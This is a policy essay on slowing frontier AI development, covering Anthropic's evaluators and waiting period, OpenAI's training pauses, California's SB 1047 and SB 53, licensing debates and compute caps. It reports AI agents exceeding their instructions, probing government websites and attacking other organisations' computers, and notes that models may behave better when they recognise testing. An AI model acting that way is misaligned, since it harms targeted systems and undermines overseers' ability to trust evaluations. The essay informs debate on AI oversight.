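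The first step is for every frontier company to admit embedded evaluators, such as staff from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step immediately. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it offered evaluators desks, badges and company laptops. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish findings without its editorial control.

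Amodei considers placing evaluators inside each company the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. They could reassure each company that the others were not secretly going ahead. But their job is to verify and report, so they could expose a broken promise but not stop a training run.

In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Competition law makes this difficult, because rivals who agree to develop products more slowly can look like a cartel. Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let companies discuss safety, even if the government took no part in the talks. Constantin points out that the European Union abolished individual exemptions of this kind in 2004, so it cannot grant an equivalent waiver.

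The third step is for democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones. They could start with rules that benefit everyone, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Amodei wants the United States to keep its export controls while it talks to China, and he warns that checking compliance would be hard. He does not insist on taking the steps strictly in order.

### The second essay: five principles and a 14-day wait

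On 30 November 2026 Amodei followed this plan with an outline for American legislation. Its five principles are risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier.

Companies would have to assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he does not want compliance to protect a company from liability for harm.

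The speed limit is the newest part. AI companies already use models for routine research tasks, such as writing code that filters training data. Full recursive self-improvement, with no human involved, would be the other extreme. Amodei thinks AI cannot yet do this but may soon, and that any company allowing it would be acting dangerously. He suggests that after a significantly more capable model appears, its developer should have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified agency could make the wait substantially longer.

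As an experiment, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before staff can use each model that advances the frontier for research aimed at improving capabilities. They can use the new model for safety research straight away, and can keep using older models to improve capabilities. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Amodei acknowledged that 14 days is much shorter than the wait he recommends.

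Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Amodei said the delay would give staff time to improve the model's alignment and protect its parameters from theft. The delay was a precaution, not a response to a security incident, according to Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

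| Measure | What Anthropic does now | What depends on others |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Has begun working with them | A law requiring every frontier company to admit them |
| Waiting period | Waits 14 days, as an experiment | A legal wait of 60 to 90 days or more |
| Pretraining | Delays its next model until at least January | Whether rivals delay theirs |
| Shared limits on progress | Argues for them | Agreement among companies and an antitrust waiver |
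| Blocking dangerous models | Uses its own judgement | A law and an agency able to enforce it |
| Agreement with China | Argues for it | Both governments |

Anthropic's current measures are all voluntary. Amodei hopes to formalise them over time. For now, the company could end its 14-day experiment whenever it liked, though the evaluators make it harder to do so quietly.

### What OpenAI has promised

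If the race to the top works, OpenAI should copy at least some of this. Within a day of the first essay, Sam Altman agreed that the industry should pace frontier AI development and promised independent evaluators the same kind of access. Kanchwala writes in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman also backed shared standards but said pacing did not mean stopping innovation.

OpenAI had already slowed its own work. In early August it said it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in its coming model, Astra, according to *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026). On 18 August the company published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which linked its new safeguards to Astra and the Hugging Face incident. It had paused frontier training and moved resources into safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*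 (Heath, 2026). Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concluded that Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its scaling policy, and set out stronger safeguards for its release. The policy therefore affected how OpenAI released the model but did not prevent its release.

OpenAI paused training again in late September, hours after disclosing that some of its agents had exceeded their instructions while searching government websites. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to pause again. These pauses were more drastic than Anthropic's planned delay, but they followed alarming events, and OpenAI decided for itself when training could resume.

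OpenAI's longer-term commitment is less definite. In October, it listed pacing among its policy aims and promised concrete proposals soon. Later on the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay of their own. *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold.

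OpenAI suggests measuring capability by *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model that consistently gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and better models have lower scores. Companies could compare scores if they tested their models on the same text in the same way. But perplexity does not show whether people can still monitor what a model does, which OpenAI says should determine the first threshold. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal also does not specify where that threshold would be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

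OpenAI's response gives some support to the idea of a race to the top, since Altman promised almost immediately to accept evaluators too. A company that accepts evaluators gives up some secrecy, but this does not by itself slow the company down. Neither company has persuaded the other to accept a fixed limit on its speed, so there is little evidence yet that the same pressure works for more demanding measures.

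### How much time would it buy?

Eli Lifland, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, has estimated the effects of Anthropic's measures. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he uses the project's model of AI progress to predict when AI will fully automate AI research and when it will automate nearly all white-collar work. The model's median estimates are:

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
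|---|---|---|
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The figures for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in an AI model, which Lifland calls generous. All of these estimates are very uncertain. In the model, the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks this slightly underestimates the effect.

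Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, so a 90-day wait would provide at most a quarter of the time he wants. His fifth principle might add more, because the government could block models whose safeguards were inadequate for their capabilities. Lifland doubts that this is the right method for now and prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research.

Their deeper disagreement is about how long alignment will take. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland replies that this would take many years of slowdown, even if AI speeds up safety research, and that the American lead over China is much too short to allow that. A five-month delay in the United States alone would use up most of the lead, which is estimated at six months. Lifland therefore wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United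 States is serious, while the US government tries to negotiate an agreement such as Plan A. If China insisted on racing, he would have the companies resume development as slowly as they could without losing.

Amodei also wants talks with China, but the second essay discusses them so little that Lifland infers Amodei considers a domestic slowdown sufficient. Amodei does not say this explicitly, but he does say that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. If he is wrong about how quickly researchers can solve alignment, his plan leaves the United States depending on an agreement with China that it has not yet secured.

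Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, makes a blunter criticism in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposes that Anthropic is six model generations away from building one it could no longer control. If nothing progressed during each 14-day wait, the policy would delay that model by 6 × 14 = 84 days. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After reading about the 14-day waits, he revised the slower speed to 85 kilometres an hour.

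By the same arithmetic, a wait of 60 to 90 days would gain 360 to 540 days, close to what Amodei wants. Lifland's much lower estimates suggest that this is too optimistic, although he and Häggström measure the time to different events. Developers can also keep improving AI with their older models while they wait, which Häggström deliberately leaves out of his calculation.

Amodei presents the 14-day wait as a small first step, and Lifland agrees that it has some value as practice. Häggström objects that Anthropic will not adopt even the 60-day wait unless its competitors do the same. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay, whatever others do. People who share his fear disagree about whether a careful company should stop alone, but the objection to the 14-day wait does not depend on that. If Anthropic could delay pretraining for six weeks, it could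 perhaps accept a longer wait as well.

### Did careful companies help to create the race?

Amodei assumes that the race would happen without Anthropic, but several critics reply that Anthropic is one of the companies driving it. Mowshowitz argues that the company pushes others to race by racing to build superintelligence itself. Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a safety lead at Anthropic, publicly supported Coxon's warning and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Although he agreed with Coxon about the danger, Hubinger had not resigned.

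The criticism has become stronger as Anthropic has grown. A small laboratory that follows the leaders can plausibly say that its absence would change little. But Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is now winning the race. It has been preparing to sell shares to the public and describing a potential market of $30 trillion. A leading company sets the level that its rivals try to reach, so it is partly responsible for the pace. It also has more power to slow frontier development than a company in third place, so the size of its concessions is a fair test of the strategy.

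Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead to serve its mission, though he admits to many mistakes. Mowshowitz considers the record mixed and says outside pressure sometimes forced the company's decisions. These sacrifices are evidence that Anthropic sometimes behaves differently from an ordinary competitor, but they do not show that it has slowed the field more than it has sped it up.

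Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but doubts that the industry should police itself. Amodei's second essay partly answers this objection, since he asks for laws that would bind Anthropic and its rivals. But he is still proposing rules for an industry in which his company has an enormous financial stake, and legislators would need advice from people without such a stake.

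## The case for licences, audits and safety laws

A company can abandon its own safety policy whenever it likes, but a law could make careful behaviour compulsory for every developer in a country. Such a law would also require far less international agreement than a treaty to halt AI development. People who accept the danger disagree about how much power the law should give officials. Their clearest dispute was over SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

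### From licences to disclosure

The strongest legal remedy is licensing, which forbids a company to train or release a model without an agency's permission. Under mandatory testing, the company may go ahead unless the tests reveal a danger and the agency blocks the model. Liability leaves the decision to the company but makes it pay for harm caused by its carelessness. The weakest remedy, a duty of disclosure, only requires the company to tell officials and the public about its precautions and accidents.

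| Remedy | Who decides | On what evidence | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | An agency, before training or release | The developer's case that the model is safe | The company may not proceed |
| Testing with power to block | An agency, usually before release | Results from official or approved testers | The agency stops the release or demands changes |
| Liability | A court, usually after harm | What the developer knew and which precautions it took | The company pays damages or penalties |
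| Disclosure | The company | Its own plans and tests, which outsiders can then criticise | The state fines it for hiding or misreporting facts |

Requiring a licence differs most from giving an agency the power to block models when the evidence about a model's safety is unclear. Under a licensing law, the model stays out of use while its safety is in doubt, whereas an agency that must justify blocking it may let it through. Audits can support any of these laws, since an outside auditor can check whether a company took the precautions it describes.

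### Why ask for permission first?

In the United States, a company must convince the Food and Drug Administration that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it. An aircraft maker needs approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for each new design. Max Tegmark compared SB 1047 to the rule that medicines must go through clinical trials. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei wants "an FAA for AI", a federal agency that could, from its first day, block a model's release.

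The best argument for acting in advance is that courts cannot repair the worst harms. Nobody could sue after human extinction, and even after a much smaller catastrophe, the responsible company might be unable to pay the damages. A company in that position has too little financial reason to prevent the catastrophe. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, says AI companies already have reason to be careful because they face "significant liability", as Huamani (2026) reports in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, but this is plausible only for ordinary accidents.

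A law would also reduce the penalty for being careful, because a company's rivals would have to wait too.

Governments may intervene even without a licensing law. In June 2026 the Trump administration used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes two and a half weeks of negotiations over their release, which followed no established procedure. Hoping to avoid the same treatment, OpenAI agreed to offer GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted, until it was cleared for public release after further talks and testing. Someone who dislikes licensing might still prefer published rules to case-by-case negotiations like these.

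The comparison with medicines has limits. Unlike a drug, an AI system may recognise that it is being tested and behave better, which is one reason to look for signs of deception. A check just before release may also come too late. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July belonged to a company that was still testing them. But drug companies need permission before they start testing on people, so the comparison arguably supports earlier checks on AI too.

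### What SB 1047 would have required

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. According to the legislation tracker LegiPlex, an early version asked developers to judge, before training a model, whether they could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that it would have a hazardous capability. This resembled a licence, except that the developer made the judgement. Another early version would have created a Frontier Model Division within the state government, according to the State Assembly's analysis. Wiener removed the division in August, along with the threat of perjury charges.

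The final text, available in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train. It also covered new versions of those models if the further training cost more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10^25 operations. From 2027 a state agency could change the computing thresholds.

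The bill was aimed at "critical harm", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. It also included equally serious harm from an AI acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a crime. Developers were not responsible for harm from information people could easily find elsewhere.

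Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it from theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a detailed safety plan. It had to publish the plan with only necessary redactions, and the state's Attorney General could demand the full version. Before releasing the model or using it for anything beyond training and testing, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. It could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of such harm.

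Under the bill, outside auditors would check compliance every year from 2026, and companies would have 72 hours to report safety incidents. The bill would also protect employees who reported dangers. A Board of Frontier Models would approve the agency's rules, and its nine members could have no financial interest in the companies it regulated.

These requirements did not amount to a licence, because the developer decided whether its model was safe enough. The Attorney General could sue if that decision broke the law. Civil penalties for developers applied mainly when a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. For a first violation, they could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and for later violations, 30%. A court could also award damages or order the company to change its conduct.

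The legal standard was "reasonable care", which courts already use in negligence cases. Mowshowitz stressed in *Guide to SB 1047* that developers did not have to prove their models safe or prevent every harm. A court could consider whether a company's precautions were better or worse than its competitors'. This might have encouraged companies to copy the most careful developer, but if the whole industry was careless, the comparison would have helped them all.

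### A split among people who feared AI

Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Turing Award for their work on AI, supported the bill, as did Elon Musk, Daniel Kokotajlo and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it. At least 113 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking Newsom to approve it.

Some opponents of SB 1047, such as Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, had long dismissed fears of extinction. But OpenAI also opposed the bill, even though Sam Altman, its chief executive, had signed the 2023 extinction statement and supported federal licences. The company argued that the bill would hurt innovation and that rules for frontier AI should come from the federal government. These positions can be consistent, but with no federal law in prospect, opposing the state bill meant accepting no binding rules for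 the time being.

Anthropic first asked for substantial amendments. It wanted the state to punish companies when poor safety plans led to catastrophe, and to enforce much less before any harm occurred. Wiener accepted many of its suggestions and replaced a requirement for "reasonable assurance" with one for reasonable care. Amodei then told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic was not certain and still found parts of the bill worrying.

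Two years later Amodei was asking for an agency that could block a model before it did any harm, a stronger power than the one his company had helped to weaken. He may have changed his position because models had become more dangerous, or because Anthropic can now afford such regulation more easily than its smaller competitors, or both.

The final bill passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In a statement (Governor of California, 2024), he objected that it would apply "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not anyone was using it in a high-risk setting. He also warned that focusing on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

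Newsom's complaint about small models was reasonable, though the agency's power to change the thresholds partly addressed it. His preference for judging AI by its use is less convincing for the dangers the bill covered, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous even if most customers use it to write emails.

### The narrower laws that followed

Newsom asked a group of experts for advice and welcomed their report in June 2025 (Governor of California, 2025). Wiener had already introduced a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto. It has been in force since January 2026. Developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks and apply safety standards. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, they have 15 days to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat. The law also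 protects whistleblowers and lets the Attorney General seek civil penalties (Governor of California, 2025).

SB 53 kept much of the earlier bill's required disclosure but dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases and the compulsory audits. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, opposes copying SB 53 nationally. Its *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that a federal law should require developers to avoid releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks, and should let agencies set binding standards. One of the legislature's own findings in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) is that smaller or less advanced developers may eventually pose a catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be needed.

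Narrowing the bill won over one important critic, Anthropic. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic backed SB 53 before Newsom signed it, but that OpenAI did not endorse it. OpenAI's objections later softened, and its *a blueprint for a federal framework* lists SB 53 among the "building blocks" of a national system.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, originally barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law. The resulting law sets transparency, safety and reporting requirements for large developers.

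The dispute over SB 1047 therefore led to a weaker remedy first. Stronger proposals returned in September 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had attacked other organisations' computers. That month, Newsom signed two laws creating a system of independent verifiers and a registry of AI auditors. On 18 September he also ordered state agencies to recommend outside evaluators, independent checks of companies' safety plans, and a way to shut down dangerous models. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, points out that some of these ideas, including the "kill switch", were in SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed.

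In November, the agencies proposed that the state should set safety standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and use. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). This goes beyond SB 1047, which let developers write their own safety plans and decide when to shut a model down. But these are only recommendations, which Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work on with the legislature from January 2027, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

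The two-year delay had at least one practical drawback. In his order, Newsom asked how to extend incident reporting to cases in which a company loses control of a model, such as the recent hackings. SB 1047 already covered models acting without a user's request if the incident demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, so it might have required companies to report some of these cases within 72 hours. No one can know whether the bill would have prevented any of them. SB 53 was still of some use, since it gave the state safety plans for independent verifiers to check.

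### Hassabis's standards body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis proposed a national alternative, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American brokerage firms with their money and under a federal agency's supervision. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he argues that an AI regulator also needs a lot of industry money to hire scarce experts and buy enough computing power for large tests.

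The body would use benchmarks to decide which models counted as frontier models. At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models for review up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous skills in hacking and biology, and for deception or attempts to get around safeguards. They would update the tests often, perhaps every three months, and eventually write some that developers had never seen. Once the process worked reliably, any frontier model, whether American or foreign, open or closed, would have to pass before its developer could offer it in the United States. Hassabis also wants the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among frontier companies if necessary.

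The proposal begins as voluntary testing and could become, in effect, a licence for release. This makes it easier to start than Amodei's agency, but testing may matter most before it becomes compulsory. Hassabis thinks artificial general intelligence is probably only a few years away. He told Axios that he wanted the body operating by the end of the year, with a majority of independent members on its board.

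Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, all praised the plan. Altman still favours an American-led body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would certify countries and companies, and use access to frontier models and markets to make them comply. The three heads of frontier companies therefore agree on outside testing but not on who should have the final say.

A draft White House order for the federal version soon failed to win enough support within the administration, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began planning a body without government oversight. OpenAI confirmed the work in September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies hope to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, as Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority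 for Frontier AI*, but nobody has said what enforcement powers it would have. FINRA can discipline brokers because federal law generally requires them to join and a government agency supervises it. Without mandatory membership or government supervision, the new authority could set useful standards but might be powerless against a company that ignored them or left.

### Would the regulator serve the industry?

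*Regulatory capture* occurs when regulation serves the companies it was meant to restrain. Axios notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to handle a complicated approval process, while start-ups and open-source developers would struggle. In a recent public statement, Dan Hendrycks, Nate Soares and other signatories accuse Anthropic of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation".

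OpenAI and Meta opposed SB 1047, which would be odd if the bill had mainly protected large companies. The bill therefore doesn't fit the simplest version of the regulatory capture argument. But companies can also capture regulation by weakening it. They may support rules that require little more than they already do, then cite those rules as a reason not to pass stricter ones.

Industry funding adds to the risk. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) compares it to the way banks paid the agencies that rated their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. The paper, co-written by two former government advisers on AI, proposes letting companies pay for shared testing equipment but using only non-industry money to decide what counts as safe. It also calls for guaranteed access to models, because companies can now choose what outside testers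 see. These changes would reduce the companies' influence, though a regulator would still depend on experts who mostly work for those companies.

Exemptions can protect small developers. Apart from some whistleblower protections, SB 1047 did not apply to anyone who spent less than its thresholds, and Hassabis would exempt models behind the frontier. Open weights are a harder case because a developer that publishes a model cannot shut down other people's copies or control how they alter it. Critics feared that SB 1047 would lead companies such as Meta to stop publishing models to avoid being sued. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig replied that the bill would make open models safer and therefore more popular.

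### Can officials judge what is safe?

Licensing depends on reliable tests, but the Council on Foreign Relations article says there is no settled science of assessing frontier models. Models soon score so highly on many tests that the results stop being informative, and a certificate may mean little after a developer changes the model. A regulator that couldn't distinguish safe models from dangerous ones would have to either refuse almost all of them, which would amount to a halt, or approve them on the basis of their paperwork.

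The article treats this as a reason to design the regulator carefully, not to wait. A standard of reasonable care also helps, because it is based on what a careful developer would do with the best methods available and can become stricter as those methods improve. This is a good reply for dangers that researchers can already measure, such as hacking, but less reassuring for a model capable of hiding its intentions.

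The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan think licensing would fail even with better tests. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), they argued that falling training costs would make licensing increasingly hard to enforce, and that malicious developers would not apply. They also argued that it would concentrate the industry, leaving many people dependent on a few models with the same weaknesses. They would rather strengthen defences against misuse, such as computer security. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) also favours making society more resilient over restricting who can build AI, but supports incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

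Much of this argument depends on doubts about superintelligence. There is time to build defences if AI spreads slowly and people remain in control, but those defences may come too late if the first uncontrollable system could cause a catastrophe. That system would probably come from one of a few large companies, which a licensing agency could easily find. Licensing might therefore work for the first dangerous models even if it later failed against cheaper copies.

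Musk doubts that officials who don't work at the frontier can tell whether a company should release a model. He suggests giving competitors a week or two to examine the model, since they have the knowledge to find problems and a motive to expose them. But competitors might also have reason to delay a successful rival, or to be lenient in return for the same treatment. Government testers would have less reason to do either, though agencies would have to recruit enough of them.

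Others worry more about political abuse than incompetence. An administration could use a licensing power to punish a company it disliked, and the sudden freeze of Anthropic's models in June shows how much damage officials can do without clear rules. Amodei proposes writing the procedure for blocking a model into law, which would make arbitrary decisions easier to challenge in court. This would not remove the security risk identified in the Council on Foreign Relations article, which is that a body with early access to every company's most advanced models would be one of the world's most valuable targets for foreign spies.

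## The case for limiting computing power

Regulators can limit compute without judging whether a model is safe. They can count chips or add up the arithmetic operations in a training run, and people with opposed views can agree on the totals. Supporters of a halt, supporters of licensing and people who mainly want America to stay ahead of China therefore all favour some control over compute, though for different purposes.

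### Why control the hardware?

Anyone can copy an algorithm in seconds, but training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all of the most advanced ones with machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, sells. A few governments can therefore influence who gets the chips.

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues want governments to build a "Compute Pause Button", a system that could stop any training run above an agreed size. They point out that the compute used to train leading models grew 1.5 billion times in 14 years, and that much of AI's improvement depended on this growth. They would rather limit compute than rely on tests for dangerous abilities, because testers may miss a danger that nobody has thought of and because a limit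 applies before the model exists.

However, compute is only a rough guide to danger. A limit restricts a harmless model as much as a dangerous one if training them took the same number of operations.

### From reports to export bans

The mildest measure is a reporting threshold, which requires developers to tell the government about large models but does not stop them from building those models. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and gives its developer extra duties. SB 1047 set its threshold ten times higher.

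A cap forbids training above a certain size. To enforce one, officials have to know where the chips are, so most proposals for caps also require data centres to be licensed. Some proposals limit a centre's peak speed, for example to 10^20 operations per second. Running at 40% of that speed, a centre could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about a month. Al Ramiah and colleagues also want governments to keep a worldwide register of chips, record each change of owner, and make sellers check their customers' identities, as banks do.

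Manufacturers could build some of the checks into the chips. Under *offline licensing*, a chip does a fixed amount of work and then stops until it receives a new digital permit. Another design lets each chip communicate quickly only with a chosen group of others, so that nobody can combine many small groups into one large enough to train a frontier model. With such checks, inspectors might need to see less of a developer's secrets, which would help when countries don't trust each other. But a chip's owner may have years to tamper with it. Al Ramiah and colleagues also accept that these modifications are not ready for use.

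Export controls are the only instrument governments already use on a large scale. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has changed the rules several times. Unlike a cap on Chinese training runs, export controls do not require China's consent.

### A shared limit or an American lead?

Governments can control the same chips for opposite purposes. A cap that the United States and China both accept would hold back both countries, and a low enough cap would amount to a halt. Export controls hold back China while American companies carry on.

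Amodei, who wants to keep export controls while the United States negotiates, welcomes the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline is easier to combine with export controls than a cap on computing power is, because a hotline doesn't affect who is ahead.

Export controls can make a treaty harder to verify because they encourage China to make its own chips. The more it makes, the less inspectors can rely on the sales records of Nvidia and TSMC to find chips. Smugglers who now hide chips from American officials would have the same reason to hide them from treaty inspectors. The controls may also make Chinese leaders suspicious of any cap that Washington proposes, since the United States, after years of trying to keep China behind, would be asking it to stay there.

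A cap would weaken the case for export controls. If American and Chinese inspectors were watching every large data centre, the United States would have less reason to deny China chips, and China would probably demand an end to the controls in return for agreeing to the cap.

Supporters of export controls reply that an American lead gives the United States leverage, because China has more reason to accept a shared limit if it expects to lose the race. In Plan A, China agrees to a limit for this reason. Export controls would also leave fewer chips in China for inspectors to find, and a lead gives American companies some time to slow down before a deal exists.

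This is a good argument for having a lead when negotiations begin. But export controls give China a reason to sign a deal only if Washington is willing to relax them in return. People who support the controls as a bargaining tool and people who want a permanent American advantage can therefore vote for the same law today and disagree as soon as talks become serious.

### How better algorithms weaken a limit

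Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations, so a fixed limit becomes weaker each year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate how quickly this happens. They combine the results of 38 tests into a single capability score, *C*, and relate it to the number of training operations, *F*:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here *k* measures how much extra compute helps, and *b* measures the quality of the algorithms. Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models and found an average *k* of 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year. For *C* to stay the same, ln(F) must then fall by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or about 1.77, each year, which means dividing the number of operations by about six.

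The estimate is very uncertain. The individual families give rates from 1 to 50 times a year, and a different way of choosing the leading models gives a central estimate of nine. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) used an earlier figure of three. The table shows how many operations it would take to match a model that needs 10^26 today:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | After one year | After two years | After three years |
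|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 9 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^23 |

At the middle rate, a sixfold gain each year, a developer could match today's model within a cap of 10^25 operations after about 15 months, and within the draft treaty's cap of 10^24 after two years and seven months. The treaty also lets anyone keep 16 H100 chips without monitoring. Running for a year at 40% of their peak speed, those chips would perform about 2 × 10^23 operations, enough to match today's model after three and a half years of gains at that rate.

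Faster progress in algorithms also shortens the time that a halt could hold back a secret project. Carlsmith estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability halves every eight months, which is close to the older estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. If they became six times as efficient each year, a project with a tenth of the leader's compute would match today's best model in about 15 months instead of a little over two years. A project with 1.5%, the share of chips that China might hide under Plan A, would need about two years and four months instead of four years. Export controls have the same weakness, since a country with fewer chips can use better algorithms to catch up with the leader's present models.

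These calculations may be too pessimistic, because many new techniques help large training runs more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which a technique makes training 4 times as efficient at 10^25 operations but only 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20. If real techniques behave like this, someone limited to a small training run would not get the full benefit of discoveries made in large ones. Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test this, so they assumed that the gains were the same at every size.

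A limit would slow progress even if the sixfold estimate is right. The best models have improved by about 0.55 points a year on Ho and colleagues' scale, and better algorithms would account for about 0.3 of that. Freezing the size of training runs would therefore remove nearly half of the yearly improvement, assuming researchers kept finding better algorithms at the same speed.

### Most new Claude models are below 10^26

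In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new records for capability. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms and thinks training compute is no longer an adequate measure of what a model can do. A law that applied only to models above 10^26 operations would miss most of the 2026 models from one of the leading companies.

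The news alarmed some supporters of a treaty. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the website LessWrong, backslashN called it "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that depend on checking compute. Plan A calls for publishing new algorithms, assuming that inspectors are watching every group of chips large enough to use them dangerously. backslashN fears that smaller, unwatched groups may be large enough already or soon will be. Another participant concluded that secret projects would be easier than the plan allows for, so the slowdown could not last as long.

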